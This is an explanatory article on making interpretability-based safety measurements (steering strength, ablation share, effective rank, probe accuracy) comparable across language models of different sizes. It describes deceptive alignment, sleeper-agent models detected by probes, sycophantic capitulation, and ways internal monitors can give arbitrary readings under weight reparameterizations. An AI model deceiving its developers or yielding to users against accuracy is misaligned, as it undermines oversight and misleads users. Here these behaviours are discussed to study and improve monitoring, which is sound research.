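# Scale-invariant metrics for internal safety properties of neural networks

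## What is measured inside a model, and why size gets in the way

A language model is a neural network that produces text. As it turns input into output, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability is the study of these inner workings, and some researchers use it for safety, looking in the activations for signs of behavior that may not be evident from the output alone. Here, an internal safety property is a pattern in the activations that goes together with sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), deception, refusal of harmful requests, or evaluation awareness (recognizing a test as a test). Roughly speaking, a metric for such a property is scale-invariant if a given value means the same thing in a small model as in a large one.

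The case for measuring a model's internals rests on the limits of behavioral testing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard safety measures, which train and test a model on its behavior, are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model appears to follow its developers' aims while pursuing others. Such a model would pass the behavioral tests. Whether its activations would reveal the deception is an empirical question, and the basic tools for investigating it are fairly simple.

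### The residual stream

The models behind today's AI assistants are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and carries one vector for each token through a stack of layers. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result, so that the stream after layer ℓ is a running total:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

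Attention moves information from one token to another. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Models also rescale the vector before passing it to a component, a step the formula omits.

A model's width, d, is the number of coordinates in its residual stream, and its depth is the number of layers. Overall size does not determine either one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which each have between one and two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The Qwen model has 28 layers and a width of 1,536. The Llama model has fewer parameters and only 16 layers, but its width is 2,048.

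An activation vector h also has a length, the activation norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

A vector's norm is its length, so a vector with coordinates 3 and 4 has norm 5. Within one layer of one model, the norms of activation vectors lie close together. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that in eight models, from the fourth layer on, the standard deviation of the norms was never more than about 15 percent of their mean. But norms vary considerably across layers and model families, according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). Width alone can account for some of that variation. If a vector has d coordinates of typical size s, its norm is about s√d, so going from 1,536 to 2,048 coordinates lengthens the vector by about 15 percent even if the typical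 coordinate stays the same size.

### From a behavior to a direction

When a user responds to a correct factual answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", a model may switch to a wrong answer ("You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus"). Aamir and Bin Adil call this form of sycophancy capitulation. They scripted four kinds of objection (plain doubt, a claim of expertise, distress, and an appeal to what other people think) and sorted the replies into flips, where the model commits to a wrong answer; holds, where it keeps the correct one; and abandonments, where it commits to no answer. Both of the small models they tested flipped in a little over 40 percent of the exchanges that began with a correct answer.

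To look for capitulation inside the model, a researcher records the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the second answer begins. The researcher averages the vectors from exchanges that ended in a flip, averages those from exchanges that ended in a hold, and subtracts:

v = (average over flips) − (average over holds)

Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector v̂, the direction. For example, with two coordinates instead of 1,536, if the averages were (4, 3) for flips and (1, −1) for holds, v would be (3, 4), which has length 5, so v̂ would be (0.6, 0.8).

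Some questions are easier to give up on than others, and averaging without accounting for this would yield a direction that separates hard questions from easy ones. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore took the difference within each question that had produced both outcomes, then averaged these differences over questions.

The same method works for other properties. According to Barez and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal in 2024 by contrasting prompts that a model refuses with prompts that it answers.

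### Steering, ablation and probes

A difference of averages always exists, whether or not it plays a part in how the model produces its reply. Three techniques test whether it does.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv̂, to see how the output changes. If the capitulation direction controls capitulation, a positive α should produce more flips and a negative α fewer. An average can hide large differences between inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 datasets, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how far each model's preference between two answers moved. The effect varied widely from one input to the next, and on several datasets the preference moved the wrong way for nearly half of the inputs.

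Ablation removes something from the running model. It can delete a whole component, such as one layer's MLP, or it can take a single direction out of the activations:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

Here h · v̂ is the amount of h that lies along the direction. In the two-coordinate example, the activation (2, 1) has 2 units along (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting that part leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the direction. If the model then flips less often, the direction contributed to the flips. If nothing changes, the conclusion is weaker. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another path.

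A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations without changing the model. It is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the coordinates. In the running example, it would take the vector before the second answer and score how likely a flip is. The direction v̂ can also serve as a probe, with h · v̂ as the score.

The usual grade for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two flips score 3 and 1, and two holds score 2 and 0. The flip scores higher in three of the four flip-hold pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

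Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues probed sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe's direction was derived from a few generic contrasts, such as answering yes or no when asked about doing something dangerous, yet it identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it, so researchers pair probes with steering or ablation.

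### Why compare small models with large ones

Research of this kind often uses fairly small models for practical reasons. Aamir and Bin Adil's follow-up study, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), ran at full numerical precision on a single accelerator, which limited it to models of up to about 14 billion parameters. Deployed systems are often much larger, so anyone who wants to rely on an internal monitor needs to know whether a result found at 1 billion parameters still holds at 100 billion.

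Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, which they expect may widen as models grow. Measurements on a size ladder, a set of models from one family that differ in size, could show whether this is happening for a particular property. If a probe for deception gives a clearer signal at each larger size, monitoring should get easier as capability increases, but if the signal becomes less clear, a monitor that worked in the laboratory could fail on the models where failure would do the most harm. Aamir and Bin Adil set out to check, with eight models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, whether a direction for capitulation is too faint to use in a small model but strong in a larger one. If it is, a negative result on small models is weak evidence about large ones.

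Even within one model family, comparing models of different sizes does not isolate the effect of size. The models often come from separate training runs that differ in data and method. In other cases, some models are derived from others. Meta made the Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and then training the results to imitate larger models, so the three are not independent data points.

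### Why the obvious comparison fails

The capitulation directions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B cannot be compared directly, because one is a list of 1,536 numbers and the other a list of 2,048, and no angle is defined between them. Equal widths would not help much. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual axes, so rotating the whole coordinate system preserves the relevant computation. Coordinate 700 in one model therefore has no particular relation to coordinate 700 in another.

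Layer numbers are not comparable across models either. Tan and colleagues tried every layer and found that steering worked best at layer 13 in Llama-2-7B and at layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Steering both at layer 13 would have put Qwen at a disadvantage unrelated to its size.

Another way to compare models of different sizes is to count their features. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, or features, hoping that each feature stands for one concept. They could then check whether the larger model has more features for deception. But the count depends on the dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data, with different random seeds, often share fewer than half of their features. A larger dictionary also tends to split one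 feature into several, so finding twice as many deception features may mean that the model represents deception more richly or only that the dictionary is larger.

Researchers can construct a correspondence between models, but they must first train adapters for each one. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to map the activations of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 into one shared space, where a single autoencoder with 32,768 features serves all four. The autoencoder left 13 to 15 percent of the variance in that space unexplained for these models, and about 11 percent for a fifth, OLMo, which was not used to train it. These percentages do not include any information the adapters lose when mapping activations into the shared space.

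A steering coefficient is expressed in the units of a particular model's activations, so the same coefficient can have a different relative size in another model. A push of length 10 is a quarter of the length of an activation with norm 40, but a tenth of one with norm 100. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3 models of different sizes, following the common practice of adding the raw difference v without rescaling it. The push was between 0.12 and 0.27 of the activation norm and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. One model therefore received more than twice the relative dose of another under the same procedure, and a plot of responses against parameter count would have mixed the effect of size with the effect of dose.

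Width affects AUROC even though AUROC has no units. In a pilot run with 52 exchanges from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Aamir and Bin Adil got an AUROC of 0.81 when they scored the direction on the same exchanges used to compute it, and 0.53, close to chance, when they scored it on held-out questions. With about 30 coordinates per example, a difference of averages can separate almost any labeling of the data it was computed from, including a meaningless one. A wider model makes this even easier if the number of examples stays the same, so the AUROC on the training examples could rise with model size even if the model's representation of capitulation stayed just as weak.

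### Four measures that avoid matching features

Four kinds of measure avoid the need to match coordinates or features between models. A steering effect at normalized strength is the change in behavior when a researcher adds a direction whose length is a set fraction c of the activation norm. The ablation share is the fraction of a behavior, measured above a stated floor, that disappears when a researcher removes a component or direction. Effective rank counts the dimensions that a model's activations use, weighting each by its share of the variance. Probe accuracy against a matched baseline is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy that the same procedure reaches, with the same amount of data and number of dimensions, when the property of interest is absent.

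## What "scale-invariant" can mean

"Scale-invariant" can refer to three requirements, and a measure may meet one but fail the others. Avoiding feature matching is therefore not enough to make the values of these four measures comparable.

A metric is function-invariant if it stays the same under every change to the weights that leaves all of the model's outputs the same. It has a width limit if it approaches a fixed value as models get wider while their depth, training data and training method stay the same. It has a common meaning if it measures the same property in every model. For example, a capitulation score should measure capitulation in both a small and a large model, not the difficulty of the question in one of them.

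The argument for function invariance is that two sets of weights that give the same output for every input compute the same function, so a statistic that differs between them depends on which weights implement the function. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, calls invariance necessary for any statistic that researchers interpret as a property of the model's function.

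A function-invariant metric can give different values for different models. Accuracy on a fixed exam is function-invariant because two equivalent versions of a model give the same answers. A small model may still score 40 percent and a large one 80, and the exam is meant to measure that difference. Similarly, a function-invariant measure of deception could rise, fall or stay flat as models get larger.

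### Three changes that leave the outputs alone

Arithmetic is often enough to check a measure's function invariance. The three changes below alter a model's activations in different ways but leave its outputs the same.

The first change makes the whole residual stream ten times longer. In many transformers, including the Llama and Qwen models, each layer normalizes the residual vector before reading it:

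norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

The vector norm(h) has the same direction as h and length √d. The network then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which does not affect the argument. Multiplying h by 10 also multiplies ‖h‖ by 10, so norm(10h) = norm(h).

Now multiply by 10 everything that writes to the residual stream, which means the token embeddings at the start and the output matrix of every attention and MLP block. The stream starts out ten times as long. The first layer normalizes it, computes what it computed before, and adds a result that is also ten times as long. The same happens at each later layer, and a last normalization before the output removes the factor. The outputs are therefore the same, apart from a tiny constant that real models add to avoid dividing by zero. (If a model uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to compute its outputs, it needs a separate copy for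 each.)

A steering intervention with a fixed coefficient does not survive this change:

norm(10h + αv̂) = norm(h + (α/10)v̂)

The push is now ten times weaker relative to the activation. A coefficient of 10 was a quarter of the old activation norm of 40, but it is a fortieth of the new norm of 400. A researcher who applied the same coefficient to both versions would conclude that one is harder to steer, although users could not tell them apart. Relative strength, which sets the push as a fraction of the activation norm, removes this discrepancy.

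Adding the raw difference of averages, v, also works here, since both averages grow tenfold and v grows with them. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) covers the general case, in which a rewrite turns h into Ah for some invertible matrix A and the steering vector must become Av to have the same effect. A difference of averages changes this way automatically. But a recipe that has the same effect on all versions of one model can still give different models different relative doses, as happened in Wu, Zhao and Chen's Qwen3 experiments.

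In an ordinary transformer, the factor of 10 has to be the same at every layer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes a version in which each layer has its own factor. This also leaves the outputs unchanged, but it requires an extra multiplication on the path that carries the stream past each layer, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have. The ratio between the norms at two layers is therefore invariant under changes that keep the standard architecture but arbitrary if changes like this one are also allowed, so a claim of function invariance is incomplete without the class of changes it covers.

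The second change affects a single neuron inside an MLP. Recent language models mostly use a gated MLP, which computes two numbers for each hidden neuron, one from a gate projection and one from an up-projection. It passes the gate's number through a curved function, φ, and multiplies the two. The result is the neuron's activation, and a down-projection then writes it back to the residual stream:

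neuron's contribution = φ(gate) × up × (its column of the down-projection)

If φ(gate) is 0.5 and the up-projection gives 4, the activation is 2 and the neuron contributes twice its column. If we multiply the neuron's up-projection by 10 and divide its column by 10, the activation becomes 20 but the contribution is unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general form, in which every neuron can have its own nonzero factor. The gate cannot be rescaled this way because φ is curved, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out. With the common choice φ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), φ(10) is about 10, but 10 × φ(1) is only about 7.3.

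This rescaling leaves the outputs the same but changes the spectrum of the hidden activations, which is the list of variances along their main directions. For example, two uncorrelated neurons that each have variance 1 use two dimensions equally, so their effective rank is 2. Scaling the first neuron by 10 raises its variance to 100, or 99 percent of the total, and the effective rank falls to almost 1. A probe based on a difference of averages also changes. The factor of 10 enters both the activation and the probe's direction, so the neuron counts 100 times as much in the score. The residual stream is unaffected, so the same statistics don't change if they are computed there.

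The third change produces a model of a different width. Write every coordinate of the residual stream twice, so that h becomes (h, h), and halve all the weights that read from it. Each reader now adds two half-size copies, ½Wh + ½Wh = Wh, and gets the value it got before. Normalization still works because the average squared coordinate is the same. But the norm grows:

‖(h, h)‖ = √(‖h‖² + ‖h‖²) = √2 · ‖h‖

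Duplicating the vector (3, 4), for example, gives (3, 4, 3, 4) and raises its norm from 5 to √50, or about 7.07. A unit direction spreads its length over both copies, so a fixed coefficient α acts like α/√2 in the original model. The variances in the residual stream double, but each main direction keeps its share of the total, so the effective rank is unchanged. The effective rank divided by width, which looks like a natural correction for size, falls by half.

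| Quantity | Stream multiplied by 10 | One neuron scaled by 10 and undone | Every coordinate duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | × 10 | same | × √2 |
| Effect of a fixed steering coefficient α | that of α/10 | same | that of α/√2 |
| Effect at a fixed relative strength | same | same | same |
| Variance shares, residual stream | same | same | same |
| Variance shares, hidden layer of the MLP | same | different | same |

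### How far published measurements move

In 2026 several researchers modified trained networks in function-preserving ways and recorded which measurements changed. Karasan's study is the closest to the measures discussed here because it concerns a count of dimensions in language model activations.

The count came from parallel analysis, a standard way of deciding how many dimensions of a dataset are more than noise. It shuffles the values of each coordinate separately, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and keeps the directions whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled data. Karasan used the count in a score for whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, with a threshold for a yes-or-no decision. He then rotated the residual streams of five models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, adjusting the weights to compensate. The models generated the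 same tokens as before on test prompts.

In the median comparison, the rotation changed the count for 79 percent of passages and the decision for 26 percent. The changes in the count were mostly small, with a median of 2 when the original counts were typically around 39, but they moved many scores across the threshold. When Karasan repeated the shuffling with a new random seed and without the rotation, none of 1,200 decisions changed.

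Rotation changes the counts because it changes the shuffled comparison data. It leaves the spectrum of the real activations unchanged, yet 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed in a version of the experiment that relied only on this spectrum. For example, if all the variance lies along one coordinate, shuffling that coordinate doesn't affect the variance, so the real data never exceed the shuffled data and the count is 0. Rotating the same data by 45 degrees splits the variance between two correlated coordinates. Shuffling then breaks the correlation, the largest variance in the shuffled data drops to about half, and (with enough data) the count is 1.

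When a measure subtracts a comparison score, as with probe accuracy against a matched baseline, a poorly chosen baseline can make an invariant score depend on the coordinates. Karasan also proves that this problem extends beyond shuffling. No procedure that uses only the recorded activations and behaves consistently under all rotations can both preserve the distribution of every coordinate and remove the correlations between them. Random data with the same total variance, spread evenly in all directions, avoid this conflict because they do not preserve the coordinate distributions.

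Two alternative scores that do not depend on the coordinates changed by less than one ten-millionth under rotation. They separated passages with the evidence from those without it about as well as the original score did, with median AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703.

In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) compared two ways of ranking the importance of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. One common ranking uses gradients, which measure how quickly the model's error changes as its weights change. The other measures how much the output changes when a head is removed. A head decides where to attend by multiplying the outputs of two matrices, so multiplying one matrix by a factor and dividing the other by it leaves the result unchanged. Kim rescaled both this pair and the pair that carries the information itself. Across 66 tests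 on layers of text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three for the gradient ranking. For the removal ranking, the top three were the same in all 66 tests.

Kim took two equivalent versions of a movie-review classifier and removed the 22 heads that gradients ranked lowest in each. The two lists differed in only four heads, but one pruned model had an accuracy of 95 percent and the other 51 percent, close to chance. He also proves that suitable rescaling factors can produce any ranking, provided the gradients are not zero. The same rescaling of up- and down-projections as in the example above changed the ranking of neurons in TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters.

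Large factors of this kind are a stress test, and the eight public models that Kim checked were only mildly unbalanced to begin with. But he notes that some compression methods routinely rescale or rotate a network, so two copies of a released model may already differ in this way.

Angles between activations can also change. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, stretched the last hidden layer of two small image classifiers and undid the stretch in the output layer's weights. The cosine similarity between pairs of activations, which measures the angle between them, changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both networks, the lists of each activation's ten nearest neighbors before and after the stretch had an average overlap of 0.72 (shared members divided by all distinct members), or about eight of ten neighbors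 unchanged.

Cain's result does not carry over directly to the residual stream of a transformer. Stretching the stream along one axis would change the length that the model divides by when it normalizes, which would generally change the outputs. Rotating the stream or rescaling all of it by a common factor leaves the outputs unchanged and preserves all angles. Whether a measurement such as an angle is arbitrary therefore depends on where in the network it is taken.

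Metrics computed from weights alone are the most exposed. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, examine a family of metrics that are supposed to show how well a layer is trained without running the network on any data. Their theorem concerns a network with two layers separated by a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number b and dividing the second layer's by b cancels out:

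(1/b) W₂ · ReLU(b W₁x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x)

But the metrics are computed from the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁, which all grow by a factor of b². With b = 100, the largest eigenvalue becomes 10,000 times as large. For every metric in the family except α, we can choose b to push the value above or below any given number without changing the outputs. α stays the same because it describes how quickly the eigenvalues fall off from largest to smallest, which depends only on their ratios.

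The argument follows a precedent, as Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Many researchers had thought that a network generalizes better to new data if its training ended in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error, than in a sharp one. In 2017 Dinh and colleagues constructed networks that computed the same function but had arbitrarily different sharpness. Since equivalent networks generalize equally well, sharpness as researchers then measured it could not explain generalization.

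### What happens as width grows

Function invariance concerns versions of one model. For models of different widths, *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) uses elementary linear algebra to derive a fairly definite prediction about the activation norm.

One approach requires training to change the activations by a useful amount at any width. The typical size of an activation vector's coordinates, and of their change in a training step, should then neither vanish nor explode as the network gets wider. For a layer with n coordinates, this means that the norms of the activation vector and of its change should both be proportional to √n.

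Whether it does depends on the spectral norm of its weight matrix, written ‖W‖, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Suppose a layer takes a vector with n₀ coordinates and norm √n₀ and produces one with n₁ coordinates. If its spectral norm is √(n₁/n₀), then

‖h₁‖ = ‖Wh₀‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖h₀‖ = √(n₁/n₀) · √n₀ = √n₁

This is only an upper bound, but Yang and colleagues show that the actual norm is not much smaller, because the matrix does not lengthen h₀ far less than it lengthens other vectors. An n × n matrix of random numbers with standard deviation σ lengthens a given vector by a factor of about σ√n and no vector by a factor of more than about 2σ√n, so the norm is about half the bound at any width.

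A training step on one example changes the matrix most along the activation vector that the layer received, so the layer's output for that example changes as much as the update's spectral norm allows. If the updates also have a spectral norm proportional to √(n₁/n₀), the activations keep a norm proportional to √n₁ throughout training.

In a transformer, the residual stream is a sum of such outputs, one from the embedding and one from each attention and MLP block. If the depth is fixed, the norm of the sum is also proportional to √d, unless the outputs cancel. Quadrupling the width from 1,536 to 6,144 should therefore double the norm and halve the relative size of a push with a fixed coefficient. The raw norm grows without bound as width increases, but ‖h‖/√d can converge. Dividing by √d also corrects the norm in the duplication example, where doubling the width multiplied it by √2.

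The derivation does not determine how the norm depends on depth. It also describes networks trained according to a particular rule, and Yang and colleagues point out that the standard way of setting up a network does not follow it. Dividing by √d therefore relies on a prediction that may fail for published models, while dividing by the measured norm needs no prediction.

Some quantities have a width limit in one architecture but not in another. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) examines the stable rank of hidden activations, a count of dimensions equal to the total variance divided by the largest variance along any one direction (without first subtracting the mean). In an experiment with random inputs and untrained weights, the stable rank stayed below a constant as a ReLU network got wider, but grew in proportion to width in a gated MLP. The stable rank could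 therefore rise steadily across a series of gated models of increasing size, even before any training.

The most direct evidence on trained networks comes from *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov et al., 2023). Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained image classifiers and language models at a range of widths, with a parameterization that keeps learning comparable as width changes and the rest of the setup fixed. They call a property consistent if, beyond some width, its values all fall within a small interval with high probability.

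Early in training, wide networks had the same error, made nearly the same predictions on individual test examples, and had similar internal structure, including the pattern of similarities between inputs and, in the language models, the pattern of attention between tokens. On a simple image task, networks only 128 wide behaved almost like much wider ones throughout training. On ImageNet, a harder image task, this took a width of about 512.

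Language tasks needed far wider networks, about 4,000 wide for one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Narrower models fell behind wider ones as training went on, and each increase in width delayed this. Part of the gap came from random variation in the starting weights. This effect shrinks with width, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes it. But averaging several narrow networks still gave worse results than a single wide one, so the narrow networks had also learned something systematically different.

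The result is more encouraging for comparisons between wide models of similar width than for the models in most interpretability studies. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a width of 1,536 and was trained on far more text than Wikitext-103 contains. If the required width keeps growing with training, a model of that size is probably much too narrow for width to have stopped mattering. Public model families also change depth along with width, a combination Vyas and colleagues did not test.

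A measure can change as models get wider and still be accurate. Wider models in these experiments learned their task better, and an accurate measure of what they had learned should reflect that. The width limit is most useful as a check in controlled conditions. If a measure keeps rising with width when the networks' predictions and internal structure already agree across widths, the rise is due to the way the measurement is made.

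### Why an invariant number can still change its meaning

A metric can be function-invariant and have a width limit without measuring anything, as would a rule that assigned the number 7 to every network. Real measures fail in less obvious ways. Suppose the direction for capitulation in a small model mostly separates hesitant wording from confident wording, while in a large model it separates accepting the user's claim from rejecting it. Steering at a fixed relative strength could give an invariant result in both models, and the results would be in the same units. But because the two directions separate different things, comparing the results would provide little evidence about whether capitulation gets easier to control with size.

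Later work on sharpness shows that this problem arises in practice. After the criticism by Dinh and colleagues, researchers developed adaptive sharpness, which scales each disturbance to the size of the weight it disturbs and so cancels the effect of rescaling. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether it predicts how well modern networks generalize in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Across their experiments, it correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. Making sharpness invariant to rescaling had removed one objection to it without establishing what it measured. Andriushchenko and colleagues also chose not to compare networks of different width or depth, reasoning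 that these have different error surfaces.

The metric α passes the rescaling test that the other weight-only metrics fail, but it too can change greatly with little effect on accuracy. Its proponents regard values between 2 and 6 as the sign of a well-trained layer. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits while holding α between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. They also reset single layers of trained networks to their values from before training. For the middle layers, this lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points but often moved α far outside the 2 to 6 range. The resets are weaker evidence than the changes in the theorem, because they preserve the network's function only approximately, while the theorem's changes preserve it exactly.

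A measure without function invariance can still be useful. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the overall size of a network's weights, which rescaling can change arbitrarily, still helped to explain generalization among networks trained with a common method that penalizes large weights. A shared training method can keep the arbitrary scale roughly constant, so raw numbers have some value within one carefully controlled set of models, but much less across model families, whose training methods differ.

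It would be easier to show that a metric means the same thing in two models if the models behaved identically. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard technical assumptions, the final-layer activations of two such models differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift, so any property a linear probe can read from one can also be read by a linear probe from the other. Small and large language models do not behave identically, so the theorem does not apply to comparisons between models of different sizes.

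The agreement that Vyas and colleagues observed offers partial support. If two networks represent the same inputs as similar and make the same predictions, a direction that corresponds to capitulation in one probably has a counterpart in the other. But this inference requires the whole pattern of similarities to agree, which is a much stronger condition than a single number converging, and it weakens as narrow and wide language models diverge. When models have diverged, a researcher has to establish what the number means in each one separately, by checking that it tracks the behavior on new examples and that intervening on the activations changes that behavior.

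## How to express the strength of a steering intervention

Two models' responses to steering are comparable only if the pushes to their activations are the same size in some relevant sense. Researchers measure the size of a push by its raw length, its length relative to the activation, the angle through which it turns the activation, or its effect on the scores of output tokens.

### The four units

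The raw coefficient α in h′ = h + αv̂ is the length of the vector added to the activation h, with no adjustment for the scale of the activations.

Relative strength, c, sets the length as a fraction of the activation norm:

h′ = h + c‖h‖v̂

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses this unit, with a separate norm for each token that it steers.

Rotation turns the activation toward the direction without changing its length. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate an activation by an angle θ with the formula

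h′ = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · p̂

where p̂ is the part of the direction perpendicular to h, rescaled to length 1. For example, rotating the activation (10, 0) by 30 degrees toward (0, 1) gives about (8.7, 5), which also has length 10.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, calibrate the push to its effect on the output. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a built-in direction for each of many human-readable concepts. It computes a score, or logit, for every token y in its vocabulary as the product h · w_y, where w_y is a list of weights for that token. A push of length α along v̂ therefore changes the logit of y by α(v̂ · w_y). Madsen and colleagues choose α so that the largest of these changes equals a fixed target τ:

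α = τ / max_y (v̂ · w_y)

With τ = 10, a concept whose largest product is 0.5 gets a coefficient of 20, and one whose largest product is 2 gets a coefficient of 5. Without this adjustment, the same coefficient would shift the output more for some concepts than for others.

Output calibration is better suited to comparing concepts within one model than to comparing models. In an ordinary transformer, later layers transform the push and a final normalization divides it by the activation norm, but the formula leaves out both steps. If the whole residual stream were ten times longer, the formula would give the same α, but that α would have a tenth of the effect. Measuring the change in logits directly would solve this problem. But if every model gets whatever push moves its most affected token's logit by 10, the experiment still can't show which model is easiest to move. The most affected token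 may also have little to do with the property of interest, since a property such as capitulation is a feature of a whole reply.

### The same push at two widths

In a model whose activation coordinates have a typical size of 1, the activation norm is about the square root of the width. It is √1,024 = 32 at a width of 1,024 and √8,192 ≈ 90.5 at a width of 8,192. A steering vector of length 8 is therefore 25 percent of the activation norm in the narrower model but only 8.8 percent in the wider one.

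| | Width 1,024 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | 32 | 90.5 |
| Relative strength of a push of length 8 | 0.25 | 0.088 |
| Angle through which it turns a perpendicular activation | 14.0° | 5.1° |
| Length of a push with relative strength 0.25 | 8 | 22.6 |

If the steering push is perpendicular to the activation, the two are the short sides of a right triangle, so the push turns the activation by an angle θ with tan θ = c, where c is the relative strength. Wu, Zhao and Chen measured relative strengths of 0.12 to 0.27 in Qwen3 models, which would turn the activation by about 7 to 15 degrees if the push were perpendicular.

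If the activation is not perpendicular to the direction, the result also depends on the starting angle. Let s be the cosine of the angle between h and v̂ before the push. The cosine after the push is

(s + c) / √(1 + 2sc + c²)

The norm cancels, so at a given relative strength, any two activations that start at the same angle end at the same angle, whatever the width of the model. At c = 0.25, an activation with s = 0 turns 14 degrees and ends at a cosine of 0.24, while one with s = 0.3 turns 12.5 degrees and ends at a cosine of 0.50.

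For pushes of this size, relative strength and angle are nearly interchangeable. They diverge for larger pushes because adding a vector also lengthens the activation. A perpendicular push with c = 1 turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41 percent longer, while one with c = 3 turns it by 72 degrees and makes it more than three times as long.

Relative strength also passes the duplication test. With every coordinate written twice, the norm is √2‖h‖ and the unit direction is (v̂, v̂)/√2, so the push is

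c · √2‖h‖ · (v̂, v̂)/√2 = (c‖h‖v̂, c‖h‖v̂)

Each copy receives exactly the push that the original model received. The angle between the activation and the direction is the same as well.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between real models. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* tests several existing methods that add a vector, using coefficients based on earlier work: 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B, 4 to 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 13 to 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Its own method rotates activations, and on a test of truthfulness the best limit on the rotation was about 0.7 radians (40 degrees) for Mistral, 0.6 for Llama and 0.4 (23 degrees) for Qwen. Qwen therefore appears the hardest of the three to steer when measured by coefficient, but the easiest when measured by angle. This comparison is rough because the methods also differ in other ways.

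### Which norm to use

Applying a relative strength requires a value for ‖h‖, which depends on the choice of tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured norms at three-quarters of the depth of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. At the last token of the prompt, they found that the norm's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged between 6 and 9 percent in the six Llama and Qwen models but 53 percent in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's figure ranged from 17 percent on biomedical questions to 88 percent on scientific papers.

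When activation norms vary by 8 percent, one coefficient based on the average norm works reasonably well for every prompt. A push intended to be 25 percent of the activation norm will usually be between 23 and 27 percent. Gemma's norms vary much more, so the same push would be 50 percent of the norm for an activation with half the average norm, and 17 percent for one with one and a half times the average. In such a model, the push has to be scaled to each activation separately.

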